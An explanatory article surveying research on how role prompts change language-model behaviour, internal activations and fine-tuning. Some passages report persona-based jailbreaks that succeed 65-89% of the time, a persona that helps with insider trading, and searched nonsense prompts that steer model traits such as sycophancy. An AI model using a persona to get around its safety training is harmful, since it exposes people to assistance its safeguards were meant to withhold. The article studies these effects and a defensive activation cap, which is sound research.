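
### The toy model fits some results and misses others

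The second row of the table looks a lot like the results for o4-mini, where expert roles brought no reliable gain and all three low-knowledge roles reduced accuracy on the science questions. It also fits the tests in which none of 162 roles beat having no role. Matching the expert to the subject gave a tiny advantage, which is roughly what one would expect. If an unrelated expert role provides no evidence either way, accuracy stays at 78%, only 2 points below its level with a matching role.

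The police officer role is harder to explain, because it helped GPT-3.5 with simple arithmetic as much as the mathematician role did. Being a police officer is hardly evidence of mathematical skill, so in the toy model that role should have had almost no effect. Something other than expertise must have raised the score.

Part of the trouble may be the assumption that a role affects the answer only by changing which persona the model adopts, so that the role's wording makes no further difference once the task and persona are fixed. *R2A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026), which uses almost the same formula, states this assumption openly. In real prompts, a role can also contain a hint about the question, change the format of the answer or lengthen the prompt. The narrow experts that a model wrote for each question, such as an expert in the ceiling function, clearly violated this assumption.

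In the toy model, the role is also equally strong evidence before and after training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, give reason to doubt this. They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured how much the model's choice between two answers shifted. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and its trained version.

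They measured the effects in log odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. On that scale, raising the expert's prior to 0.95 shrinks the gap between the toy model's expert and layperson roles to 0.68 times its former size. In the real models, the average effect after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model, so in some of them personas came to matter much more. More extreme probabilities in trained models may explain part of this growth, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because they would enlarge every effect by the same factor. In OLMo-3, instruction tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effects of gender in all three kinds of task.

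Zhou and colleagues asked about opinions, decisions and social judgements, where no set of correct answers limits how much a persona can change the response. A model could therefore become more responsive to personas on those questions and still gain nothing from being given an expert role in an exam. But training must do more than narrow the distribution over personas. It may also teach models to give a stated persona more weight.

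### Four rival explanations

**A role is shorthand for instructions.** "Housing lawyer" may simply stand for a certain audience, format and standard. If so, a prompt that spells these out should do just as well without the lawyer. Reynolds and McDonell's test of French-to-English translation comes close to this comparison. They used two sizes of GPT-3 and scored the output by its overlap with reference translations, with higher scores being better:

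| Prompt, without worked examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original wording | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| The labels "French:" and "English:" | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| A "masterful French translator" translates "flawlessly" | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Most of the improvement over the original wording came with the plain labels, which mention no expert. GPT-3 had often failed to attempt a translation when given the original wording. The prompt that mentioned a masterful translator scored 3 points higher than the plain labels on the smaller model and slightly lower on the larger one.

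The idea that a role is shorthand for a format can't easily explain a change in facts, so a sharper test is to give the model a role whose knowledge is wrong in a known way, such as a doctor writing in 1900. If the role affects only format and manner, the answers should contain modern medicine in old-fashioned prose. If the model uses the role to infer who is writing, the answers should also contain the medical errors of the period, even though the prompt mentions none of them.

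**A role may prompt longer reasoning.** If so, its effect should disappear when the prompts with and without the role both ask for written steps, and in models that reason at length anyway. This probably best explains the large gains on puzzles in 2023, and it fits the results for reasoning models with expert roles. It doesn't explain why low-knowledge roles still lowered o4-mini's performance, unless they made it reason less. Researchers could check that by comparing the length of its reasoning with and without those roles.

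A role might help only because it adds text to the prompt. If so, an irrelevant sentence of the same length should work as well. Some evidence supports this. Bland replies that never mentioned a role helped GPT-3.5 with a letter puzzle, and in two small reasoning models, randomly chosen personas did as well as suitable ones. But adding "Abrakadabra!" to the prompt did not improve arithmetic in 2022, and adding names and favourite colours mostly made results worse. Extra text also can't explain losses that match the content of the role, such as the drop in accuracy when GPT-3.5 played a "math rookie".

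**The model follows a learned rule.** Post-training can include many prompts that assign a role, and responses that comply. A model could learn from these to write in whatever role the prompt names, without inferring anything about a person. If this explanation is right, base models should barely respond to personas, and a persona should affect only the traits that the prompt mentions.

Neither prediction holds up well. Zhou and colleagues found persona effects in the base models, and the effects generally kept the same direction after training. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested whether a persona also affects traits it doesn't mention. They told models that a user liked or disliked risk, then asked whether the user would choose a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. In all 13 models they tested, changing the user's attitude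 to risk also shifted choices like this one. Such shifts would be expected if a model infers what the person is like, because people's traits tend to go together, but not if it only applies a rule about following the stated role.

Ren and colleagues' next result doesn't fit either explanation well. They added a statement that the user had no preference about colour, or about the other trait being tested. The user's attitude to risk should then have stopped affecting the choice of phone case. Yet across five open models, 38% to 76% of the 477 test cases still shifted noticeably, compared with at most 3.6% when the prompt gave a definite preference instead. A model working from a coherent picture of someone who doesn't care about colour would not produce this result. The shifts look more like the effect of a loose association, such as one between risk and bright colours, that a clear instruction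 can override but a statement of indifference cannot.

The four rival explanations can all be partly right alongside inference about a writer. For example, training could strengthen associations from pretraining, while the role also sets the format and lengthens the answer. To measure how much of the effect each one explains, researchers would have to compare prompts that name the role with prompts that spell out its instructions, ask for steps or add an irrelevant sentence. They would need to use the same questions for every prompt and test both base and trained models.

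### Objections to the simulation picture

The word "persona" can be defined broadly enough to cover almost anything. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) counts thinking style, writing style, language and even long-term memory as parts of a simulated character. If "someone who works step by step" is a persona, then longer reasoning and format are no longer rival explanations, and the persona theory can't predict results because it fits all of them.

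Zhang and colleagues run into this problem. They gave a model the role of an accountable professional, which helped on some tasks, made little difference on others and made results worse on a few. They use their formula to explain this: the role favoured personas that suited some tasks better than others. But the algebra allows that explanation whatever the results are. To make it a prediction, someone would first have to measure how well each persona does on each task, then forecast the effect of a new role.

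A different objection is that current models have too much evidence about what they are to mistake themselves for someone else. Suppose a prompt tells a model that it is John F. Kennedy. The model also receives programming problems, has access to a Python interpreter and writes fluently in dozens of languages, all of which fit an AI assistant but not Kennedy. Its training data also contain a lot about how language models work and who uses them, and reinforcement learning adds experience of acting and seeing the results. On this argument, the Assistant isn't just one more character, because it describes the system much more accurately than Kennedy does.

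If that is right, the toy model is wrong about what a role is evidence for. "You are a physicist" is good evidence that a user wants the sort of answer a physicist would give, but it tells a chat model very little about who is writing, since the writer is plainly an AI. The model remains the Assistant but adopts a physicist's manner, and how literally it does so depends on its training. This would explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 responded so differently to the research librarian role.

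One could test this by giving a model the same role description in two forms, as an instruction and as the byline of an article to continue. If the model uses any available clue to infer who is writing, the two forms should have similar effects. If it treats an instruction as a request to an assistant, the effects should differ, most of all for roles that imply ignorance.

These systems don't know themselves perfectly, though. Anthropic reports that a Claude model once promised to deliver employees' snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. This mistake is easier to explain if the model was drawing on human characters than if it had an accurate picture of itself.

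Anthropic is unsure how complete the persona selection model is, and whether it will remain a good description as post-training grows. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about superintelligent AI, goes further and calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave in future. The main reason for doubt is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers even when no human writer would have reached them the same way. It could therefore make a model good at mathematics in every role it plays.

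Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for base models in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, but they argue that instruction tuning leaves a model with one consistent voice, so its personality hardly depends on the context. In seven pairs of open models, human text was much less predictable to the instruction-tuned versions than their own output was, while the base models predicted both about equally well. This shows that tuning moved the models away from the full range of human writers, but the study tested how well models imitate users, which is a different task from answering as an expert.

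The toy model can show the difference between a default that has become expert and personas that have all become competent. If the expert's prior stays at 0.95 but training has also raised the layperson's accuracy from 40% to 75%, the layperson role lowers the model's accuracy by 2 points instead of 16. An expert role would look useless in both cases, so only a test with roles that imply ignorance can distinguish them. The losses in o4-mini suggest that its personas had not all become competent. Qwen3-32B may be closer to that point, since its accuracy on competition maths hardly depended on the role.

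## What changes inside the model when it is given a role?

A role instruction changes the numbers a model computes while it writes, and researchers can trace some of those changes to particular parts of the network. When they alter the same numbers directly, the model plays roles more or less readily, so the internal changes help cause the behaviour. The clearest changes concern who is speaking and how. Researchers have found little sign inside these models that an expert role gives access to extra knowledge, which fits the exam results.

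### What researchers can see and change

A language model is a stack of layers. As it reads a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model), and each layer adds to those numbers. A layer has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, which is how "lawyer" at the top of a prompt can affect a sentence written much later. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final numbers into probabilities for the next token.

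A prompt does not change a model's weights, so a role can only work through the activations. Researchers need a copy of the model to study these, so outside researchers use open models. The models discussed here have between 1 and 70 billion parameters and are much less capable than the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Following one word through the network

Activation patching shows which parts of a model carry the effect of a word. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when told it is "a good student" and wrongly when told it is "a bad student". A researcher runs the "good" prompt and saves the activations, then runs the "bad" prompt but replaces one component's output with the saved version. If the correct answer becomes more likely, that component carries part of the effect of changing "bad" to "good".

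Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, did this with Llama 3.2 1B and about 14,000 MMLU exam questions. Their 16 roles were all students, described by a single word such as "good", "dull", "Asian" or "White". For each patch they measured

$$\Delta_r = \Delta l_{\text{correct}} - \overline{\Delta l}_{\text{ABCD}},$$

where $l$ is the model's raw score for an answer letter. If a patch raises the correct letter's score by 1.0 and the average of all four by 0.3, then $\Delta_r$ is 0.7. Subtracting the average removes changes that favour every letter equally.

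The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 stood out among the model's 16 layers. The early MLPs affected the answer almost entirely through later layers. Poonia and Jain concluded that these MLPs turn the role word into a richer representation of its meaning, which attention in the middle layers then uses to shape the answer. When they replaced the early MLPs' activations with those from the "good student" prompt, several attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) gave much less weight to the word "Asian".

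A 3-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results, and a small Qwen model also showed strong effects in two other places. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. The internal direction associated with a persona changed gradually in the early layers, changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B), and stayed stable after that.

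The effect on accuracy was tiny. These are the questions on which the small Llama's answer was right with only one of two roles:

| Roles compared | Right only with the first | Right only with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Good student, bad student | 272 | 245 |
| Good student, sharp student | 71 | 72 |
| Helpful assistant, Asian student | 262 | 227 |

The model answered 27 more questions correctly as the good student than as the bad one, a difference of 0.2 percentage points that could be luck. There was a real difference on a more sensitive measure, the average probability of the correct answer, which was about 0.3 points lower with the unflattering words than with the flattering ones.

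Poonia and Jain also argue that roles such as "Asian student" introduce a bias that hampers reasoning, because patching in activations from the "helpful assistant" prompt improved the answers. But they tested this only on the 262 questions that the model had answered correctly as an assistant and incorrectly as an Asian student, so the assistant activations were almost certain to help. On the 227 questions with the reverse result, the student role would presumably have looked better. The patching therefore shows which parts of the model carry a role's effect, but not whether the role harms reasoning.

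### A direction for "chemist"

If a role produces a recognisable pattern of activations, perhaps one could leave out the prompt and add the pattern directly. Adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it runs is called steering. Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, tried it for 29 roles on seven open models. They built the pattern for "chemist" as follows:

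1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 128 short requests that various chemists might make, such as a pharmaceutical chemist who analyses medical devices.
2. The researchers ran a model on these requests and on 128 general ones, and recorded the activations.
3. They subtracted the average for the general requests from the average for the chemists' requests.

Subtracting the average activations on general requests from the average on the chemists' requests gives a direction in the space of activations, $d = \mu_{\text{chemist}} - \mu_{\text{general}}$. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) on the chemists' requests and (3, 2) on the general ones. The direction would be (2, 0). Adding it to a state of (4, 7) gives (6, 7). Removing it from the same state gives (0, 7), because removal deletes everything along that direction.

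They tested the directions on 2,457 MMLU questions from eight fields. These are results for Qwen-7B-Chat, converted from relative changes into approximate accuracies:

| Direction | Questions | Unchanged | Added at strength 1 | Added at strength 3 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Natural science | 43% | 44% | 45% | 42% |
| Mathematician | Mathematics | 24% | 24% | 30% | 23% |
| Doctor | Medicine | 62% | 65% | 62% | 46% |
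| Psychologist | Psychology | 66% | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Dentist | Medicine | 62% | 63% | 63% | 25% |
| Dentist | Politics | 78% | 78% | 78% | 26% |

Most of the gains are small, and many may be due to chance. For each role and strength, Potertì and colleagues tried many combinations of layer and token position and kept the one that scored best on the matching test questions. They did not check the chosen combinations on new questions.

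The largest gain was in mathematics, where the score started at 24%, about what guessing among four options would give. The mathematician direction was not the only one that raised it. The chemist direction took the mathematics score to 29%, a bigger improvement than it brought in natural science. Perhaps these directions changed which answer letters the model favoured.

Removing a direction could hurt the model's performance far more than adding it helped, but the harm wasn't specific to the role's subject either. Without the dentist direction, the model did no better than guessing on questions about both medicine and politics. That direction must have overlapped with something the model needs to answer any multiple-choice question.

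Potertì and colleagues also tested whether the directions that improved scores represented the roles they were labelled with. They asked each model what a diamond symbol represents while adding a direction to its activations. With one chemist direction, Llama 3.1 8B replied that the symbol stood for a small molecule or functional group. But a second model judged that only 16% of the 6,810 directions that improved scores had steered the reply towards the intended role. Even a chemist direction that passes this test may represent chemistry as a topic rather than a chemist as a speaker, because the researchers built it from questions chemists might ask and never told the model to be a chemist.

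They conclude that changing the activations affects performance more than a role prompt does. For the effect of prompts, they rely on the study by Zheng and colleagues, in which none of 162 roles helped. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same models and choose the best prompt and the best direction using questions that are not in the final test.

### Where the default persona lies

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded activations in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models played roles. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and leviathan, and asked 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. They used a judge model to discard answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get one point for each role in what they call persona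 space.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among roles. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other.

On the first direction, the default persona was almost at the consultant end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles. On the next nine directions, it was well inside the range, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer edge. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the default persona's average activations minus the average over all fully played roles.

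This map depends on the choice of roles. A list with so many spirits and monsters was likely to produce a main direction running from theatrical to businesslike, and a list of 275 professions might have produced a different one. But the steering experiments show that the axis affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant end, such as researcher and lawyer, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models typically took on the role but still identified themselves as AI. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen named the company that developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made the models' writing mystical and theatrical, whatever their role.

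These results support the objection that a chat model given a professional role remains the assistant and adopts a physicist's or lawyer's manner. They may also help explain why expert roles change exam scores so little, since those roles are similar to the model's default assistant role. This explanation is a guess, because Lu and colleagues didn't compare accuracy across roles.

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When the researchers took it from the assistant-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and used it to steer the base models, the text described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The persona selection model would predict this.

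### Ordinary conversation also moves the model

A model can drift along the axis without any role instruction. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept all three models near the assistant end. Conversations that resembled therapy or pressed the model about its own nature moved them steadily away from that end.

The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but it was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So what the user asks next can weaken the effect of a role set at the start of a conversation. In one case, a prompt made Qwen an information broker who helped with insider trading, and its activations started far from the assistant end. After several ordinary requests for explanations, they returned to the normal range, and Qwen then refused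 to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. The same process could explain why personas faded over long conversations in *Persistent Personas?*.

To keep models near the default, the researchers set a minimum for how far the activations extend along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

$h$ stands for the activations, $v$ for the axis and $\tau$ for the minimum. If the minimum is 10 and the activations reach 7 along the axis, the rule adds 3 units. If they reach 12, it adds nothing. Without the rule, prompts that use a persona to get around safety training succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. The rule cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, describes the models as only loosely tethered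 to the assistant persona.

That persona also varies by language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two separate English extractions scored 0.969 against each other. Spanish scored 0.911 against English, and Swahili scored only 0.378. Noise explains part of the low Swahili score but not most of it, because two separate Swahili extractions scored 0.886 against each other. The default persona was also nearer the role-playing end of the axis in languages with less text on the web. A role could therefore have a different effect in Swahili than in English, though Yoo and colleagues tested this only with a prompt designed to get around safety training.

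### Assigned roles keep parts of the assistant

An axis reduces a persona to a position on a line. A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed picture. This second network learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a childlike tone or the topic of teaching.

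In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma-3-4B, a small model with 34 layers. They compared the model when it answered as itself, when it answered in a role, and when it wrote a story with characters. The roles were Jamy (a janitor), Jane (an English teacher), a factory robot and a dog named Poppy. Each user message expressed one of 25 emotions, because the researchers expected emotional conversations to bring out differences between speakers.

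The researchers kept features that were active often enough and differed between settings, then strengthened and weakened each one to see what it did. Some features added a tone, others added a concept, and a few made the speaker behave more like the assistant.

| Number of features | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features kept | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Present in both the default and the assigned roles | 30 | 44 | 24 |
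| Present in both the default and the stories | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Tone features | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept features | 2 | 24 | 42 |

The assigned roles shared many features with the default assistant, while the stories shared very few. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every role, including the dog. Features for the assistant's typical traits were active in 82% of default samples on average and 57% of role samples, but in at most about 2% of stories.

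The roles separated from each other in the later layers. At layer 17, Jane had features for teaching and friendliness, while Poppy had features for a young child and a childlike tone. The number of features that all four roles shared with the assistant fell from 24 at layer 9 to 9 at layer 22. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role keeps a core of assistant features and adds its own, rather than replacing the assistant with an unrelated speaker.

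They also found two features that seemed to help switch the model from talking about a character to talking as one. They call the latter Immersive Simulation Mode. One feature was active in 4% of default samples. It was active in nearly all samples for the janitor, robot and dog, but in only 45% of Jane's. Jane is a teacher, which is already much like the assistant, so her role may need less of a switch. This matches Lu and colleagues' finding that professional roles lie near the default.

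Llama 3.1 8B, examined with a separately trained set of sparse autoencoders, gave similar results. The default assistant shared 27 to 45 features per layer with the roles and at most 4 with the stories. The clearest switching feature was never active in the default assistant's single replies and almost always active in roles. In longer emotional conversations, however, its activation rose to the roles' average level by the fourth turn without any role instruction.

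The numerical contrast with stories is less convincing than it looks, because the requests differed too. The assistant and the roles answered much the same emotional messages, and many were identical except for the line that assigned the role. In the story setting, the user just asked for a story, so there was little reason for a feature for comforting the user to be active, whoever the characters were. A stricter test would put the same message inside a story and have a character reply to it. If the assistant features stayed inactive, the difference would depend on the kind of speaker and not on the kind of request.

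The study also didn't test the role of a lawyer or physicist, or measure whether answers were correct. It shows how four characters are built from features, mostly in emotional small talk, and its findings may not apply to a model told to review a lease as an expert.

### Prompts chosen for their effect on activations

Researchers can also work backwards, by picking a change in the activations and searching for a prompt that produces it. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, did this for three unwanted traits: agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, giving false answers, and preferring short-term rewards. For each trait they found a direction $v$, for example by subtracting average activations as Potertì and colleagues had done. Then they searched for an eight-token prompt $t$ whose activations $e(t)$ pointed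 away from it, by maximising

$$f(t) = -\frac{\langle e(t), v \rangle}{\lVert e(t) \rVert}.$$

The search repeatedly swapped tokens and kept the swaps that raised this score, with a penalty for text the model found improbable.

The prompts with the strongest effects were often incoherent. One that made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to agree with users was a fragment about the "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher". Prompts from this search reduced how often the model chose the agreeable answer from 72% to about 50%, while a hand-written instruction reduced it to 70%. The chosen direction mattered, because the search produced prompts that didn't help when the researchers replaced the trait's direction with a random one.

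Battle and Gollapudi's *Star Trek* prompt came from a search for prompts with high test scores, and it did badly on new questions. Saini and colleagues provide better evidence that a prompt can work without making sense to a reader, because they chose in advance which internal change the prompt should produce. A prompt affects the model through the activations it produces, and a strange string of tokens can produce some of the same changes as a sensible sentence.

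But the prompts may not have made the model more honest. Saini and colleagues treat a score of 50% as ideal because the model then neither systematically agrees nor disagrees with the user, but a model that picked between the two answers at random would also score 50%. Some of the prompts contained the letter "B", which made the model more likely to choose option B. When the search started from a readable sentence, the prompts it found stayed closer to normal English and were somewhat less effective. All three targets were traits, so it is unknown whether the method could find a nonsensical substitute for "You are a physicist".

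### A changed representation is not a better answer

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested roles with outdated knowledge, like the doctor writing in 1900, and also looked inside the model. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 15 historical roles, including Charles Darwin in 1882. For each role, they wrote false statements the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and other false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

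To measure whether the model represented each statement as true, Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. With a role prompt, the model identified itself as the historical figure every time, and as Darwin it denied knowing about DNA. For all 15 roles, the probe's scores shifted in the expected direction, favouring falsehoods the person would have believed over other falsehoods. But the researchers concluded that prompting changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true.

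If so, a role that implies ignorance mostly makes a model leave out information it contains. This is consistent with the finding that low-knowledge roles reduced o4-mini's accuracy, though nobody has probed that model's internals. It also suggests why an expert role adds so little, since the model already contains a record of what is true and the role mainly affects which parts of it appear in the output.

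Longer role-play can change the probe's readings more. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations to Gemma 3 27B in which a model discussed its own consciousness or came to describe itself as a god. The probe's readings reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, and it classed the originally "true" answers as false. Its readings on basic science questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes this as evidence that a model's representation of truth depends on its current persona. That may hold for claims about the character, but Sturgeon's results and the stable science readings suggest that it doesn't hold for most facts about the world.

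A probe may not measure belief. When Lampinen and colleagues told the model it was "opposite day" and should answer everything wrongly, a simple truth probe reversed its readings even for basic science. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer that fitted the conversation, which had always been the true one in the probe's training data. The researchers then trained a probe to give correct readings despite this instruction, but its readings still reversed for the role-play topics.

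Changing the internal representation doesn't always change what the model writes. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports this in Llama 3.1 8B, based on a small experiment with one pair of personas, a deadpan nurse and an anxious programming student.

In the missing experiment on expert roles, researchers would give a model the same exam questions with many expert roles, measure how far each role moves the activations, and check whether larger movements go with more correct answers. They would need to include reasoning models, because Lu and colleagues tested none and turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning after reading a role has much more time to drift back to its default before it answers.

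## How can fine-tuning make a prompt unnecessary?

Fine-tuning makes a prompt unnecessary when the trained model does by default what it used to do only with the prompt. Developers can train the model on examples and rankings of good answers, train it to copy the outputs of a prompted model, or reward it for correct results. These methods work best when the prompt would be the same for everyone. But developers also train models to follow prompts more closely, so a role instruction may become less necessary and still change the output more when someone uses it.

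### A helpful default replaced a prompt

InstructGPT behaved like an assistant without the prompt that GPT-3 needed. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a reasonable prompt for the comparison. Two members of the team each spent an hour with GPT-3 and wrote their two best openings, and the team kept the one whose outputs got the highest score from the reward model. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the contractors' examples worked better than this prompt, and reinforcement learning improved the results further. The team compared only four openings, so a better prompt might have closed more of the gap.

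Training also produced behaviour that users would otherwise have to ask for. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases when summarising a text or answering questions from it, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also somewhat more truthful on questions that invite common misconceptions, without being instructed to tell the truth. For other tasks, training mostly made an existing ability easier to use. Ouyang and colleagues noted that GPT-3 could already answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, but needed more careful prompting to do so.

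### Context distillation copies a prompt's effect into the weights

Context distillation, unlike InstructGPT's training, aims to reproduce the effect of a particular prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned Anthropic's early language models into assistants by putting 14 invented conversations before every request. The conversations totaled about 4,600 words, which took up space in the prompt and required extra computation each time.

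Fine-tuning the model on those 14 conversations teaches it something different from what it picks up when they are in the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63. The model will continue with 64, because it treats the list as the start of the text. A model fine-tuned on the same list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't learn to start its next text with 64. Fine-tuning on a prompt makes the model more likely to write the prompt, while the developer wants it to respond as if it had already read the prompt.

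Context distillation therefore trains on the outputs. With $c$ for the prompt, $x$ for a request and $y$ for an answer, the training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, which receives the prompt and stays fixed, and $p_\theta$ is the copy being trained, which doesn't receive the prompt. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ measures how badly $q$ matches $p$, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

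Take a prompt that tells the model to start a lease review with the riskiest clause. With the prompt, suppose the model starts that way 80% of the time and with a general summary 20% of the time. Without it, the figures are 30% and 70%. The divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.53.$$

Training changes the weights to reduce this divergence. If the unprompted model reaches 75% and 25%, the divergence falls to about 0.007, and the developer can delete the prompt with little effect on how reviews begin.

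In Askell and colleagues' tests, distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. People preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation may have lost a little of the prompt's benefit.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) applied the method to more kinds of prompt. In one experiment, the prompted model saw a description of the task with good and bad examples, while the student saw only the input. Training raised the student's score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the prompted model. The student therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap while using an eleventh of the tokens.

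They also distilled step-by-step reasoning. A small model learned to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out its steps, and the student then trained on the final answers alone. The student's accuracy without writing any steps rose from 0% to about 95%. A larger general-purpose model improved only from 1% to 17% on eight-digit sums.

A model fine-tuned to imitate its prompted version can gain only what the prompt contributed. When Snell and colleagues distilled explanations of why answers were right or wrong, the fine-tuned model tended to gain most on the tasks where the explanations had helped the prompted model most ($r = 0.75$). Distilling "You are a physicist" should therefore do little for exam accuracy, since including the role in the prompt does little for it.

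Newer versions train the student on its own answers. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student answers without the prompt and is then corrected using the probabilities the prompted model assigns to that same answer. The student is therefore trained on the kind of text it will produce when it runs without the prompt.

### Reasoning training absorbed "Let's think step by step"

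Reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains a model without having it copy a prompted model's outputs. The best-known public account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers gave a base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded correct answers in the required format, but did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

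$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The correct attempts get a value of about $+1.73$ and the wrong ones about $-0.58$, so training makes text like the correct attempts more likely. If longer attempts with more checking are correct more often, training also makes the model write longer attempts. If all 16 attempts fail, every value is zero and training on that question doesn't change the model.

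The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, while its responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. It learned to recheck its work and try other approaches. Because it does this without being asked, users don't need to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

Training did more here than absorb a prompt. The training prompt already told the model to think before answering, and the base model presumably had that instruction when it scored 15.6%. If so, the gains beyond 15.6% came from training. Reinforcement learning can take a model well past the performance of a prompted one, whereas distillation aims to match it. The finished R1 model also did worse when a prompt contained worked examples, and DeepSeek advised users to just describe the problem and the output format.

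*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) examined what such training adds. The researchers let a base model write the text and used a reasoning model to decide when to steer it towards a particular kind of reasoning step. By their measure, this recovered roughly 76% of the performance for models trained by reinforcement learning, with steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. It recovered far less for models that had learned by imitating a reasoning model's output. With reinforcement learning, then, much of the ability was already in the base model and training taught the model when to use it, so the comparison with a prompt fits reinforcement learning better than imitation.

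### PRISM tries to train expert roles into a model

If a role helps on some requests and hurts on others, a developer could train in only the helpful part. Hu, Rostami and Thomason tried this in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, the study that found better ratings and lower exam scores with personas. Their method, PRISM, has five stages:

1. For each of 12 personas, the model writes requests that the persona should be good at.
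2. It answers every request twice, with the persona and without.
3. It compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona wins only if its answer wins both times.
4. A small network, the gate, learns to predict from a request whether the persona would win.
5. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, learns by context distillation to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

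When a request arrives, the gate turns the adapter on or leaves the original model alone. The researchers averaged 15 scores, covering open-ended tasks, exam questions and refusals of harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | No persona | Matching persona in the prompt | Adapter without a gate | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.9 | 71.4 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
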